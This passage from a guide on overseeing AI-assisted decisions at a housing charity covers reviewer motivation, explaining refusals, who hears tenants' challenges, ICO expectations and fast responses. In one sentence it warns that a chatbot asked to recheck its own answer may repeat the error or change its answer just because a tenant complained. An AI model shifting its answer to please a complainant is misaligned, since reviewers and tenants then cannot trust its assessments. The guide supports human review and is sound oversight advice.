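Reviewing is dull work, and people do it worse when it seems pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight university tutors spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. They disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their corrections made any difference. Being able to share examples with other tutors helped, but they remained unsure of their impact. This was a small group, but acting on the findings costs a charity almost nothing. The director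 can tell the office manager when a correction got a tenant their money, and staff can discuss one difficult case at the weekly meeting.

### When someone challenges the decision

The people who lose out from a decision are often the first to know that it was wrong, but they can only help correct it if the charity tells them what it relied on. A good refusal gives the facts that settled the case, what would have changed the answer, what part AI played, and the name and phone number of the person who will hear a challenge.

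UK law requires an explanation and a route to challenge only when software alone made a significant decision, but both make sense after any refusal. The ICO expects organisations to explain how to object when they give the decision, and says in its draft that the process needn't be complicated. It also warns that unclear explanations create work, because people challenge decisions they might have accepted if they had understood them. A housing charity should let tenants object by phone as well as by form, since some can't easily fill one in.

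Someone other than the original decider should hear the challenge and have the power to change the result. At the charity, the director can hear challenges to the office manager's grants and the casework manager's refusals to represent tenants. A trustee who took no part in the first decision can hear challenges to the director's decisions, including dismissals. The receptionist may take the call but shouldn't have to defend the refusal.

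The person hearing the challenge should follow the same order as the first decider, starting with the source material and any new evidence from the tenant, then reading the first decider's reasons and the chatbot's page. Asking the chatbot whether its first answer was right is a poor substitute, because it may repeat the mistake or change its answer just because the tenant complained. The ICO advises keeping a record of how the person reviewed the case, and treats frequent reversals as a possible sign of a fault in the system. A charity may get only four challenges a year, so even one successful challenge is enough reason to look for other tenants it refused on the same ground.

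The legal limit of one month for responding is far too long for many of these cases. A tenant without heating needs an answer the same day, and the charity can make a temporary payment while someone looks into it. A job applicant gains very little from winning a challenge after somebody else has started work, so the charity should send rejections at least a week before the interviews and keep one interview slot free.

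A sole owner has no colleague to hear a challenge to a decision. Two shopkeepers could agree to hear challenges to each other's decisions, if the customer or worker affected lets them share the file. This would give that person a real chance of changing the decision only if each owner promised beforehand to accept the other's answer.
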